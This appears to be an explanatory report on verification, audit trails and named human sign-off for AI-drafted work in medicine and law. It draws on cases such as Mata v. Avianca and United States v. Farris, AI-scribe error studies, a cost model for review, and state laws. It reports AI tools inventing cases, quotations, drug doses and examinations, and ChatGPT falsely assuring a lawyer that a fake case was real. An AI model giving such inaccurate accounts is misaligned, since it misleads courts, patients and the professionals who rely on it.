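# Verification, Audit Trails and Named Human Sign-Off for AI Outputs in Medicine and Law

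## Why AI-drafted work in medicine and law needs a responsible person

Doctors and lawyers increasingly use generative AI to draft clinical notes, court filings, letters and summaries. The software holds no licence, and no court or medical board can discipline it. Both professions therefore rely on a person to check the draft, approve it and take responsibility for it. *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, made the need for such a person widely known.

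### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to provide case law, and then to provide more cases. It produced decisions with party names, citation numbers, judges and reasoning.

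In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Schwartz could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) found that LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the decisions it cited. There was also no evidence that he had asked Schwartz about the research. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions that they could not find, and the court ordered LoDuca to produce the texts. He signed a second document, which attached excerpts that had also come from ChatGPT, again apparently without asking any questions. By then Schwartz had searched for the full text of one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and had not disclosed that he couldn't find it.

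Schwartz admitted in late May that the cases came from ChatGPT, and the lawyers conceded that six of the decisions did not exist. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but he faulted these two for giving up their role as gatekeepers and then standing by the fakes. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

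*Varghese* is a hallucination, which is content that a generative AI system invents and presents as fact. Anyone who searched for the case in a legal database would have found within minutes that it didn't exist. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) observed that hallucinations now often involve false quotations or false statements of law attached to real cases. These are harder to spot because the case exists, and a lawyer will find the error only by reading the decision.

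### A wrong dose in a signed note

The typical medical case attracts less attention. Many doctors now use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose a doctor tells a patient with diabetes to take less metformin, a common drug for lowering blood sugar, because the patient's kidneys have weakened. The plan in the scribe's draft is to continue the current dose. The rest of the note is accurate and well written. The doctor skims it while the next patient waits, then signs it. Three months later, a colleague relies on the chart and renews the prescription at the old dose.

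AI scribes have recorded wrong drug information in clinical notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues had physicians at the University of California, Davis Health rate drafts from a scribe during a two-month pilot in 2024. The physicians, who were looking for mistakes, found one draft that wrongly had the patient continuing metformin at the current dose and another with an improper dose in the treatment plan. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes procurement tests in which 12 of the 20 scribe products that the province approved recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Healthwatch, the patient watchdog in England, had found scribes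 getting drugs and diagnoses wrong.

Scribes can also hallucinate. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial products. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical-examination section describing the rash.

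Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment or the evidence should have led to rejecting it, partly explains why a doctor would sign a dose that he or she had just changed. Reliability and good prose both strengthen this bias. The Davis physicians judged 94.7% of the drafts free of serious error, and a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) called that figure "precisely the problem", since users are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. NPAIHB's *AI Scribe Risk Awareness* (2026), training material for clinicians, warns that a wrong word is harder to notice than a misspelling, and that people scrutinise a text less when it resembles what they would have written themselves.

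Schwartz's testimony fits the same pattern. When he could not find *Varghese*, he had enough evidence to question whether the case existed, but he told himself that it might be unpublished or difficult to access.

### What the two professions share

Doctors and lawyers both work under a licence that an authority can revoke, and both owe duties to people who cannot easily judge their work. Doctors owe these duties to their patients, while lawyers owe them to their clients and also to the court. This is why the harms that Judge Castel listed extend well beyond the client, Mata, to the opponent who paid to expose the fake opinions, the court that lost time on them, and the judges falsely named as their authors.

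Courts usually judge a professional's mistake against the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable professional in the same position. Professionals still owe this duty when software drafts their work. Experts told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that clinicians remain responsible for errors in their notes whether or not AI wrote them. According to WJLTA's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a patient who sues must show that the AI made a clinically significant error, the physician missed it, the resulting note fell below the standard of care, and the patient came to harm because of it. This combination is unlikely for any single note, but it is more likely to occur somewhere among the hundreds of thousands of notes a hospital system produces.

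Errors in both fields may surface only after they have done damage. *Mata* is unusual because litigation gives an opponent every reason to look up each citation, and Avianca's lawyers did so within two weeks. Clinics have no such opponent checking the work, and neither do contracts or letters of advice until the parties fall out. Counts of known failures are therefore a poor guide to how many occur. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a tally of 1,058 American court cases involving misuse of generative AI by early June 2026, and adds that these are only the instances that someone caught and a court reported. Healthcare Dive knew of no public malpractice case over an AI scribe, but Bill Satterwhite, a physician and attorney it interviewed, said "that doesn't mean there are zero", since such suits take a long time to go through the courts.

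Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that errors in a signed note can spread because other people and programs reuse it. They copy it into later notes, summarise it in referrals, and may repeat a wrong dose in the next medication list. Omissions spread in the same way and are harder for a reviewer to notice because nothing on the page marks the gap. In law, after Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning, the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, promptly imported its text with working links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, according to UNC Law Library.

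### Six steps from task to record

An AI output goes through six steps: assign the task, draft, check, approve, release and record. The signature comes late in this process, and the steps around it also have to be done properly.

Verification, done in the checking step, means comparing an output with something independent of it, such as the cited case, the patient's chart or a recording of the visit. Asking the same AI whether it is sure does not count. Schwartz tried that, and ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* was real. Sign-off completes the approval step. It is a recorded act by which an identified person, called the output's named verifier, approves the output for use and accepts professional responsibility for it. The recording step should leave an audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the AI received and produced, who changed or approved it, and what finally went into use.

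| Step | What happens | How it can fail while the other steps work |
|---|---|---|
| Assign | Someone decides what the AI will do and who will check it | A firm gives the work to a reviewer who has no access to the sources behind it |
| Draft | The AI produces the text, finding or recommendation | The software leaves out a symptom, and a careful reader of the draft sees no gap |
| Check | A person compares the draft with independent evidence | The reviewer corrects the grammar and never opens the sources |
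| Approve | An identified person accepts the output for use | A colleague finds an error, but the person who signs never hears of it |
| Release | The approved version goes into the chart, to the client or to the court | Someone corrects the draft and then files the uncorrected version |
| Record | The organisation keeps evidence of the earlier steps | Everyone works carefully, but the system overwrites the draft and nobody can show what changed |

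A doctor working alone with an AI scribe may complete most of these steps in under a minute and think of them as signing the note. The steps are easier to see when different people perform them, and a London case shows how release can undo a successful check. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) described a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His general practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests summaries and codes for incoming documents. The man had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the AI summary in his record listed chest pain, probably from heart disease, and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses for the diabetes. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

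The practice required a human to review every document, and a member of staff did review this one. Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, said that the staff member had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, then got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error, but another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee's view is more convincing, because a practice that relies on people to correct drafts will sometimes save an uncorrected one, and the worse the draft is, the more harm that does.

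### Preventing, proving and answering

People who defend human approval of AI work usually want to prevent errors, to be able to prove afterwards what happened, or to decide in advance who is responsible for the result. A measure that serves one of these aims may do little for the others, and much of the confusion about sign-off comes from treating them as the same.

LoDuca's signature identified a person whom the court could summon, question and fine, but it did not keep any fictitious cases out of the court's file. Signatures in medical records serve a similar purpose. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, requires the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign the entries. According to WJLTA, the signature identifies the responsible physician whether or not AI helped with the note. Fox and colleagues observe that the standard reassurance about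 scribes is that a clinician signs every note. This establishes who is responsible, but not how many wrong doses the signer fails to catch.

Proving how an error happened requires dated records. Schwartz gave the court his history of requests to ChatGPT, which allowed Castel to trace how the fake cases came about. Schwartz also submitted screenshots in which he asked whether *Varghese* was real, but the questions were undated. His first affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before the lawyers relied on the case in court, while a later declaration placed the exchange after the judge had threatened sanctions. A dated log would have settled when he asked, but it would not have stopped the filing. In the London case, the false entry in the patient's record was labelled as generated by Annie, so he could trace the diagnosis to its source, but only after the screening letter had arrived.

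Careful review can also leave no trace. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had changed nothing in 143 of them. Some of those physicians may have read carefully and found nothing to correct, while others may have signed without reading, and the editing data cannot show which. Ontario had a similar gap. Guidelines told doctors to review scribe notes, but doctors had no duty to confirm through a sign-off feature that they had done so. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended building such a confirmation into the software, though it would still record only the doctor's own claim to have reviewed the note. The recording of the visit would be stronger evidence, where it still exists and the patient can get it. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient who had to start a legal fight over the recording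 of a telehealth appointment.

Responsibility can help prevent mistakes, because people who expect to answer for a mistake have a reason to look for it. American courts rely on this when they punish careless filings. Castel quoted a Supreme Court decision describing the federal rule on signatures as an incentive to "stop, think and investigate more carefully" before filing. The incentive works only on someone with the time and means to investigate. Doctors have begun to object to carrying the risk. In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*. Such a law could change who pays the patient with the wrong metformin dose. It might also weaken the doctor's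 reason to check the dose, unless the hospital or the manufacturer took over the checking as well as the cost.

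## Sorting tasks into agent-safe, agent-assisted and human-only

The assignment step matches the amount of human work to the task. If a clinic's doctors had to approve every AI output, including appointment reminders, they would have less time to check drug doses. An AI system may complete an agent-safe task without a person approving each output. In an agent-assisted task, AI prepares the work and a person must check and approve it before use. The substance of a human-only task must come from a person, either because the law or a professional rule requires it or because review cannot make AI output safe enough.

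The classes describe tasks, not products, so a clinic may use one program for tasks in two classes. The clinic is still responsible for its agent-safe tasks and should look into complaints about them. Human-only work can also involve software, since a lawyer can dictate a letter of advice to a speech recogniser without delegating the advice itself.

Some workers draw lines like these for themselves. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2023 interviews with 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Drafting was rarely the hard part of their work with AI. Most of the effort that mattered went into making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, and they also limited what they would delegate to AI at all. A hospital or law firm needs its staff to share such limits, so it has to write down the reasons for them.

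### Six tests for placing a task

The harm an error can do depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. A receptionist can correct a wrongly booked appointment with a phone call. A lawyer can withdraw a brief, although the judge may already have read it. If software sends a confidential letter to an opponent by mistake, nobody can make the opponent forget it. Severity and reversibility are separate tests because a severe error can still be reversible. For example, staff may have weeks to correct a dangerously wrong dose in a chart before someone prescribes from it.

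The next test is how easily a reviewer can see the error, which depends on the reviewer as well as the text. A doctor who has just lowered a patient's metformin dose can recognise the old one in the draft, but a colleague covering for that doctor could catch it only if the recording survives or the patient remembers the change.

Two further tests are how often the AI errs and how well a person does the same task. Both should be measured in the setting where the AI would be used. An AI scribe's average accuracy over whole notes is a poor guide to its accuracy on drug names, where most of the products in Ontario's procurement tests failed. Doctors who write their notes from memory in the evening also leave things out, so a clinic that rejects a scribe for omitting symptoms should know how many its doctors omit.

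The last test is whether the law reserves the act for a licensed person. If it does, a licensed person must do the task, regardless of the other five tests or how well the software performs. Otherwise, evidence from use can later justify moving the task to another class.

### When a review pays for itself

Most of these tests correspond to quantities in a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that an output contains a harmful error, and *L* the loss if that error goes into use. Severity and reversibility determine *L*. Let *c* be the cost of one review and *d* the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer finds before the output is used. When errors are easy to see, *d* is higher and *c* is usually lower.

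Without review, the expected loss per output is *pL*. With review, the organisation pays *c* every time, and the share of errors that the reviewer misses, 1 − *d*, still causes harm:

Expected cost with review = *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Subtracting this from *pL* leaves *pdL* − *c*, so review pays when *c* is less than *pdL*.

Suppose that 2% of outputs contain an error that would cost $50,000, that a reviewer catches 60% of these errors, and that each review costs $40. Without review, errors cost an average of $1,000 per output. Review prevents $600 of that loss and adds $40, so the total falls to $440. If each error cost only $500, review would cost $40 to prevent an average loss of $6, and the task would be a candidate for the agent-safe class.

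This test is easy to pass. At a loss of $50,000 per error, a reviewer who caught just 5% of the errors would still pass, because each $40 review would prevent an average of $50 in losses. The losses that remain after review matter more. A clinic that produced 10,000 such outputs a year and reviewed each one once, at the 60% catch rate, would still expect 80 harmful errors and $4 million in losses. It might add a second check, whose value would depend on how many of the first reviewer's misses it found.

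| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Expected loss that remains | Total per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One review | $40 | $400 | $440 |
| Two reviews, where the second catches 60% of what the first missed | $80 | $160 | $240 |
| Two reviews, where the second catches 10% of what the first missed | $80 | $360 | $440 |

At 10%, the second review only breaks even. Two people who read the same draft without the chart tend to miss the same omissions, so a second check should use different evidence. A pharmacist who compares the dose with the patient's kidney results is likely to add more than another doctor who reads the note to check that it makes sense.

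Human-only work is the alternative when no affordable check brings the remainder low enough. Let *q* be the probability that a person working unaided makes a harmful error, and *h* the extra cost of having a person do the work. Human-only work is cheaper when *h* + *qL* is less than *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. In the example, one review leaves a harmful error in 0.8% of outputs. If unaided professionals err 1% of the time, giving them the task raises the expected loss to $500 and adds labour costs. If they err 0.3% of the time, the expected loss falls to $150, and human-only work is cheaper as long as it adds less than $290 per output. Leaving out *q* would assume that people never make mistakes, and would put far too many tasks in the human-only class.

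The cost of review, *c*, should include opening the sources and fixing what is wrong, as well as reading time. Abdulhamid and colleagues found that workers sometimes gave up on AI for a task because repairing the output took more effort than it was worth. *c* also affects *d*, so a manager who cuts *c* by halving the time for each review has no reason to expect the catch rate to stay at 60%.

### What the rule leaves out

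Average loss doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones. A task that loses $50,000 once in 50 outputs and a task that loses $10 million once in 10,000 both cost an average of $1,000 per output. The organisation will soon discover the frequent error, but it could easily run the second task a thousand times without seeing a failure. Even then, the true error rate could be nearly 3 in 1,000, thirty times the assumed rate. For tasks like this, a firm limit on what the software can do, such as a maximum dose, is safer than relying on an estimate of *p*. Errors may also occur together, because one faulty update can put the same mistake into thousands of charts before anyone notices.

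The rule also doesn't specify whose loss counts. When an insurer decides whether to cover a scan, it pays for any review of that decision, but the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. If the insurer counts only its own losses in *L*, it will review too little.

The calculation can help a professional choose between lawful arrangements, but it can't excuse them from a duty. A lawyer who treated the $5,000 penalty in *Mata* as the whole loss, with the same 2% and 60% as before, would conclude that checking citations was worthwhile only if it cost less than $60. No court would accept this as an excuse for citing a fake case, because the duty to the court does not depend on what a breach costs the lawyer.

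### Two published schemes

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to report and bill for their services. *CPT Appendix S*, which the AMA's panel revised in May 2026, classifies medical software by its output and the role of that output in care. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score or category, and a doctor or other qualified professional must interpret the data. Augmentative software derives something new from its input, such as a risk score, but draws no independent conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data itself and recommends or starts a diagnosis or treatment.

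The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, a professional must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software acts unless someone stops it, and it must give them a reasonable chance to do so, for example through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the treatment automatically and continues unless a professional intervenes, while a physician reviews how well it is working, typically over several interventions.

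According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants had struggled to tell assistive from augmentative software, and physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret an output themselves. The panel has now accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021. The AMA expects the terms to help physicians judge how much oversight a product needs, but they can only partly do so because the categories do not depend on how serious an error would be. Level III software, for example, acts without approval of each output even if a mistake could be fatal. Level I software is also called "autonomous", but its work belongs in the agent-assisted category.

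Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts by risk instead. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* covers AI agents, programs that carry out actions such as sending a message or changing a record, and sets three tiers of oversight for them. In the autonomous tier, an agent may take minor steps that someone can undo. In the notify tier, it takes steps of moderate risk without waiting, and an operator receives a notice. In the approve tier, which covers steps that are dangerous or impossible to undo, it must wait until a person agrees. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in software before the agent can act, which is more dependable than a written policy, though AWS sells the tools for it. The scheme has no human-only tier, and it doesn't account for how visible an error is, how often the AI errs or how well a person would do the same job.

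When nobody answers a request in the AWS approve tier, it passes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, whereas treatment goes ahead if nobody answers a Level II alert. A clinic should not count Level II software as agent-assisted merely because a doctor could have intervened, since a doctor who doesn't answer an alert hasn't approved the treatment.

### Acts that the law reserves to people

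The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which limited the use of AI in therapy in August 2025, sorts tasks into roughly these three classes. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and client records, including therapy notes, as long as they keep full responsibility for the output. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the client must receive written notice of the tool's purpose and consent to its use. AI may produce a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions or mental states, and later approval does not make these uses lawful. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

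The Act defines "licensed professional" to exclude physicians. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Travis Gilly points out that the law therefore covers an advanced practice psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist. He argues that the legislature wrote this exemption knowingly. The exemption does not reflect a difference in risk to the patient, who may hear the same words from the same software in either office. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026) would add an exemption for approved research programmes at academic medical centres. A representative filed the bill in February 2026, and the House referred it to its Rules Committee.

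Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026). Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had joined Illinois and Nevada. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) attributes these bans mostly to the states' power to license mental health professionals. Utah instead allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them, Quartz (2026) reported.

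Insurance laws reserve a narrower act for humans. Health insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and many use software for this. California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, restricts that software. According to Counsel Stack's *§ 1367.01*, a copy of the amended statute on a legal research site, AI may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make the determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. When a plan writes to a doctor to refuse care, it must give the name and direct telephone number or extension of the professional responsible, who is in effect a named verifier. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence,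 Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) sets out the same prohibition for the health insurers the department regulates.

The California text is less clear about approvals. Its bar on software covers only denials, delays and modifications. The sentence after that bar requires a clinician to make every "determination of medical necessity", which could include a favourable one, but it refers back to a provision that restricts only denials and modifications. Treating approvals and denials differently makes sense under the tests, because a wrong approval costs the insurer the price of a treatment, while a wrong denial can keep a sick person from getting it.

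Other states have set different limits. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes an Iowa law, in force since July, that lets AI carry out the initial review of a request. A qualified human reviewer must make any denial, and AI may not be the sole basis for it. From January 2027, Utah will require the person who refuses care to exercise independent medical judgment. Arizona passed a similar rule in 2025, which the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises as a duty to review the request independently before a denial. A ban on AI as the "sole basis" is weaker than a duty of independent judgment, because a reviewer who glances at the software's recommendation and agrees can claim to have supplied a second basis. Insurers in Washington must report what percentage of their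 denials AI aided, which will show how common the practice is there.

RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed such laws in 2026 and six others that already had them. State insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, although federal rules already require a clinician to review its denials. According to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*, an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 is meant to override most state regulation of AI. If it succeeds, the law will no longer determine which category some of these tasks belong to, and insurers will have more freedom to decide for themselves.

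### Eight tasks from a clinic and a law office

The table applies the tests to ordinary work. Each placement is a judgment unless a statute dictates it, and an organisation with good measurements of its own might reasonably judge differently.

| Task | Class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic: send reminders for routine appointments | Agent-safe | The harm is small, and the front desk can correct a wrong time |
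| Clinic: draft a note from a recorded visit | Agent-assisted | A wrong dose can injure the patient, but the doctor who was in the room can recognise it |
| Clinic: draft a treatment plan for a psychologist's client in Illinois | Agent-assisted | State law requires the psychologist to review and approve the plan |
| Clinic: conduct that client's therapy session | Human-only | State law bars AI from therapeutic communication |
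| Law office: sort incoming documents into client folders | Agent-safe | Staff can move a misfiled document, provided that the software sends nothing outside the firm |
| Law office: calculate a filing deadline | Agent-assisted | A missed deadline can end a claim, and a lawyer can check the date against the rule in minutes |
| Law office: draft a brief that cites cases | Agent-assisted | The lawyer can open every case, and the court holds the signer responsible |
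| Law office: supply a witness's account of an accident | Human-only | The account is evidence only if it comes from the witness's own memory |

Review sometimes fails as a safeguard, for example when AI drafts a witness statement. The lawyer checking the draft has no independent source for what the witness saw. The witness could check it, but a fluent draft may influence the memory they are comparing it with. An English proposal on witness statements addresses this problem.

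A small change in a task's content or use can move it to another class. A reminder for a routine check-up is agent-safe, but a colonoscopy reminder that also tells the patient when to stop taking a blood thinner is agent-assisted, because a wrong date could cause a bleed or a stroke and the patient has no reason to question it. In a law office, AI can summarise a long deposition without approval if a lawyer only uses the summary to find the right pages. If the lawyer wants to quote the summary in a brief, someone has to check it against the transcript.

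A task's category also depends on who checks the output. Drafting a visit note is agent-assisted when the doctor who saw the patient reviews the draft. If the only reviewer is a colleague who was not in the room and has no recording, the clinic has to send the draft back to the doctor who saw the patient or have that doctor write the note.

A list that puts all "document summaries" in a single class is therefore too coarse. Each entry should specify who will read the output and what will be done with it. An AI summary of a hospital letter carries little risk when a doctor reads it beside the letter, but much more when it becomes part of the patient's record, as it did in the London practice.

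## Checking an AI draft against its sources

Doctors can verify an AI summary by reading it beside the hospital letter, because the letter exists independently of the summary. If they read only the summary, however carefully, they are editing it, and they will find clumsy sentences and contradictions but rarely a false statement that fits the rest of the text.

### Five questions for a legal brief

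A brief makes claims about the law and about the facts of the case, and the lawyer has to check each kind against different sources.

| Question | What the lawyer opens | Error this catches | Error this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | A legal database, under the cited name and number | An invented case | An invented quotation from a real case |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | The full text of the decision | Invented or altered words | A genuine sentence from a case that came out the other way |
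| Does it support the proposition? | The whole decision, including its facts and outcome | A misstated holding | A correctly described case that a later court overruled |
| Is it still good law? | A list of later decisions and amendments | An overruled case or a repealed statute | A sound legal argument built on facts that no witness gave |
| Does the record support the stated facts? | The trial transcript and exhibits | Invented testimony | A case or fact that the draft leaves out |

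When checking that a cited case exists, both its name and its number must match. The citation 715 F.3d 975 refers to page 975 of volume 715 of a series of federal decisions. AI sometimes attaches an invented case name to a real number, so a lawyer who searches only for the number will find a real decision about something else. A working link isn't proof either, because Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one that shares its number, according to UNC Law Library.

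Checking that a cited case exists does not catch a false quotation or a false holding attributed to a real case. A lawyer can catch an invented quotation in a minute or two by searching the decision for the quoted words. A false holding takes longer to catch because the lawyer has to read the decision to learn who won and why.

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and warns if a court has overruled it. Lexis's citator is Shepard's, and Westlaw's is KeyCite. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, notes that a tool can start giving outdated answers when the law changes, even if the tool stays the same.

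*ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that, in a New Mexico murder appeal, the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons filed a brief containing police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. The state's supreme court fined Aarons and held him in contempt. None of the checks on the law described above would have exposed this, because only the trial record could show that these witnesses had never testified.

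### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns a brief that cited only real authorities. John Farris pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case and appealed against the trial judge's decision to increase his offence level for playing a leading role. His lawyer, Steven Howe, represented him at public expense.

Howe had a staff member upload the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform within Westlaw, to produce a first draft. He then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file, and repeated the process for a reply brief. The judges became suspicious before they read the argument, because the first brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

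The judges then found three false quotations. One supposedly came from the official commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines, and the others from two of the court's own decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. They could not find the same or similar words in any relevant authority, so a simple mix-up of citations was unlikely.

The brief also misstated what both cases had decided. It claimed the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. The court in *Anthony* did set an increase aside, but only because of how the trial judge had counted the participants, an issue irrelevant to Farris's appeal. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although that defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor.

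In February 2026 the court ordered Howe to supply a copy of each authority from Westlaw or Lexis, explain any discrepancies, and say who had written the briefs and how he had checked the citations. Howe admitted that he had not adequately verified the draft. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, which his office had acquired the previous August, and that he had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career.

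The Sixth Circuit credited his candour but still removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. It sent its opinion to the trial court, the Kentucky bar and its own chief judge, the last to consider discipline. It locked his briefs and ordered new ones from a replacement lawyer, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

The court also listed steps that lawyers using AI may need to take:

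- review and validate what the AI produces;
- consider telling clients about the AI or obtaining their informed consent;
- protect confidential information and legal privilege;
- adopt firm-wide policies on AI;
- bill ethically for work done with it;
- keep up with the rules of each jurisdiction.

Only the first of these would have caught the false quotations. The court treated checking every citation as an existing duty, whatever tools a lawyer uses, and held that Howe could not leave supervision of the AI's work to "staff".

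Howe spent his six hours on the draft. Searching for three quotations and reading how *Washington* ended would probably have taken less than one hour, and he already paid for the database he needed to do both. The time a reviewer spends is therefore weak evidence of verification unless it is clear which sources the reviewer opened.

### Legal research products also make mistakes

The judges in *Farris* warned that products from trusted legal publishers carry these risks too. They cited *Hallucination-Free?*, in which Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the AI relevant passages to write from. The AI can still misread a passage or add something that isn't in it.

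Those percentages are now mainly of historical interest because they describe how a few products handled one set of research questions, and vendors have since changed the products. They also measure how often answers were faulty, not what share of the citations in a brief will be false.

According to Williams, a newer study, *Who Checks the Citations?* by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson (2026), found that hallucination rates did not fall consistently from one generation of models to the next. A lawyer cannot learn from either study how often this year's version of a particular product will misstate a holding.

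### A correction that needed correcting

In *Barber v Morawa*, Judge Ackerman (2026) described a lawyer who failed to check citations despite several warnings. Joyce Barber had sued a surgeon over a hip replacement and lost, and she wanted a new trial over alleged jury misconduct. Her lawyer cited a nonexistent case in December 2024 and two more in February 2025. The surgeon's lawyers pointed out the fakes both times. Barber's brief to the Michigan Court of Appeals then cited a fourth nonexistent case, *Meyer v. Walker*, and most of the brief's citations did not support the points they were cited for.

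The surgeon's lawyers objected again, but the reply brief did not mention the problem. Eight months later, less than three weeks before oral argument, Barber's lawyer filed a "Notice of Correction" in which he blamed overreliance on AI research tools and assured the court that he had adopted verification protocols. He had also used AI to prepare the notice, which attributed to a real decision, *People v Miller*, two phrases that appear in a rule of evidence but not in *Miller*.

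The notice replaced an invented case with real ones, which answered the first question in the table but not the next two. A replacement citation is new AI output and needs the same checks as the original. Under Ackerman, lawyers must verify that their authorities exist, read them, and make sure they support the argument. The court ordered the lawyer to pay personally for the losses and expenses the appeal had caused the surgeon, with the trial court to set the amount, and sent its opinion to the state's Attorney Grievance Commission.

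*Barber* also shows why the third part is separate. The lawyer relied on a real Supreme Court decision, *Remmer v. United States*, under which courts presume that private contact with a juror harmed the defendant. But the presumption applies in criminal cases, and Barber's case was civil.

### Checking a clinical note

Clinical notes cite fewer outside sources than briefs do, but nearly every sentence makes a factual claim. The doctor can check these claims against the chart, which holds earlier results and prescriptions, or against a recording of the visit. Last month's kidney result will be in the chart, but only the recording can confirm that the doctor lowered the metformin dose today. If the doctor felt a lump and never mentioned it aloud, the recording can't confirm that finding. Once the clinic deletes the recording, the doctor's memory may be the only source for anything that was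 said during the visit but isn't in the chart, and that memory becomes less reliable with every patient seen afterwards.

The reviewer should check drugs, doses, sides of the body and dates in a separate pass, because one wrong word can change the treatment while the sentence still reads well. For each drug, the reviewer should check the name, the strength, how often the patient takes it, and whether the plan is to start, stop, change or continue it. The metformin error from the first section is in the plan. The draft has the right drug and a dose the patient really took, so a reviewer who only looks for that dose in the chart will find it and approve the mistake.

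A reviewer should compare "left knee" with the scan report or the referral, since the software may have written the wrong side throughout the note. If a patient says the pain began three weeks ago, the reviewer has to count back from the visit to date the onset, not from the day someone finished the note.

A reviewer can also use the recording to check whether the events described in a draft took place. In the telephone consultation that Fox and colleagues tested, the scribe's draft described a physical examination of a rash, but no one had examined the patient. A doctor who checked only the description of the rash might have found it plausible and missed the error.

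### Looking for what is missing

All these checks begin with a statement in the draft, so they can't find what the draft leaves out. Williams argues that reviewing the output can't solve this problem even in principle, and that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. As an example from law, Williams cites a New York judge who sees AI-generated filings ignore binding decisions of the state's own appellate courts.

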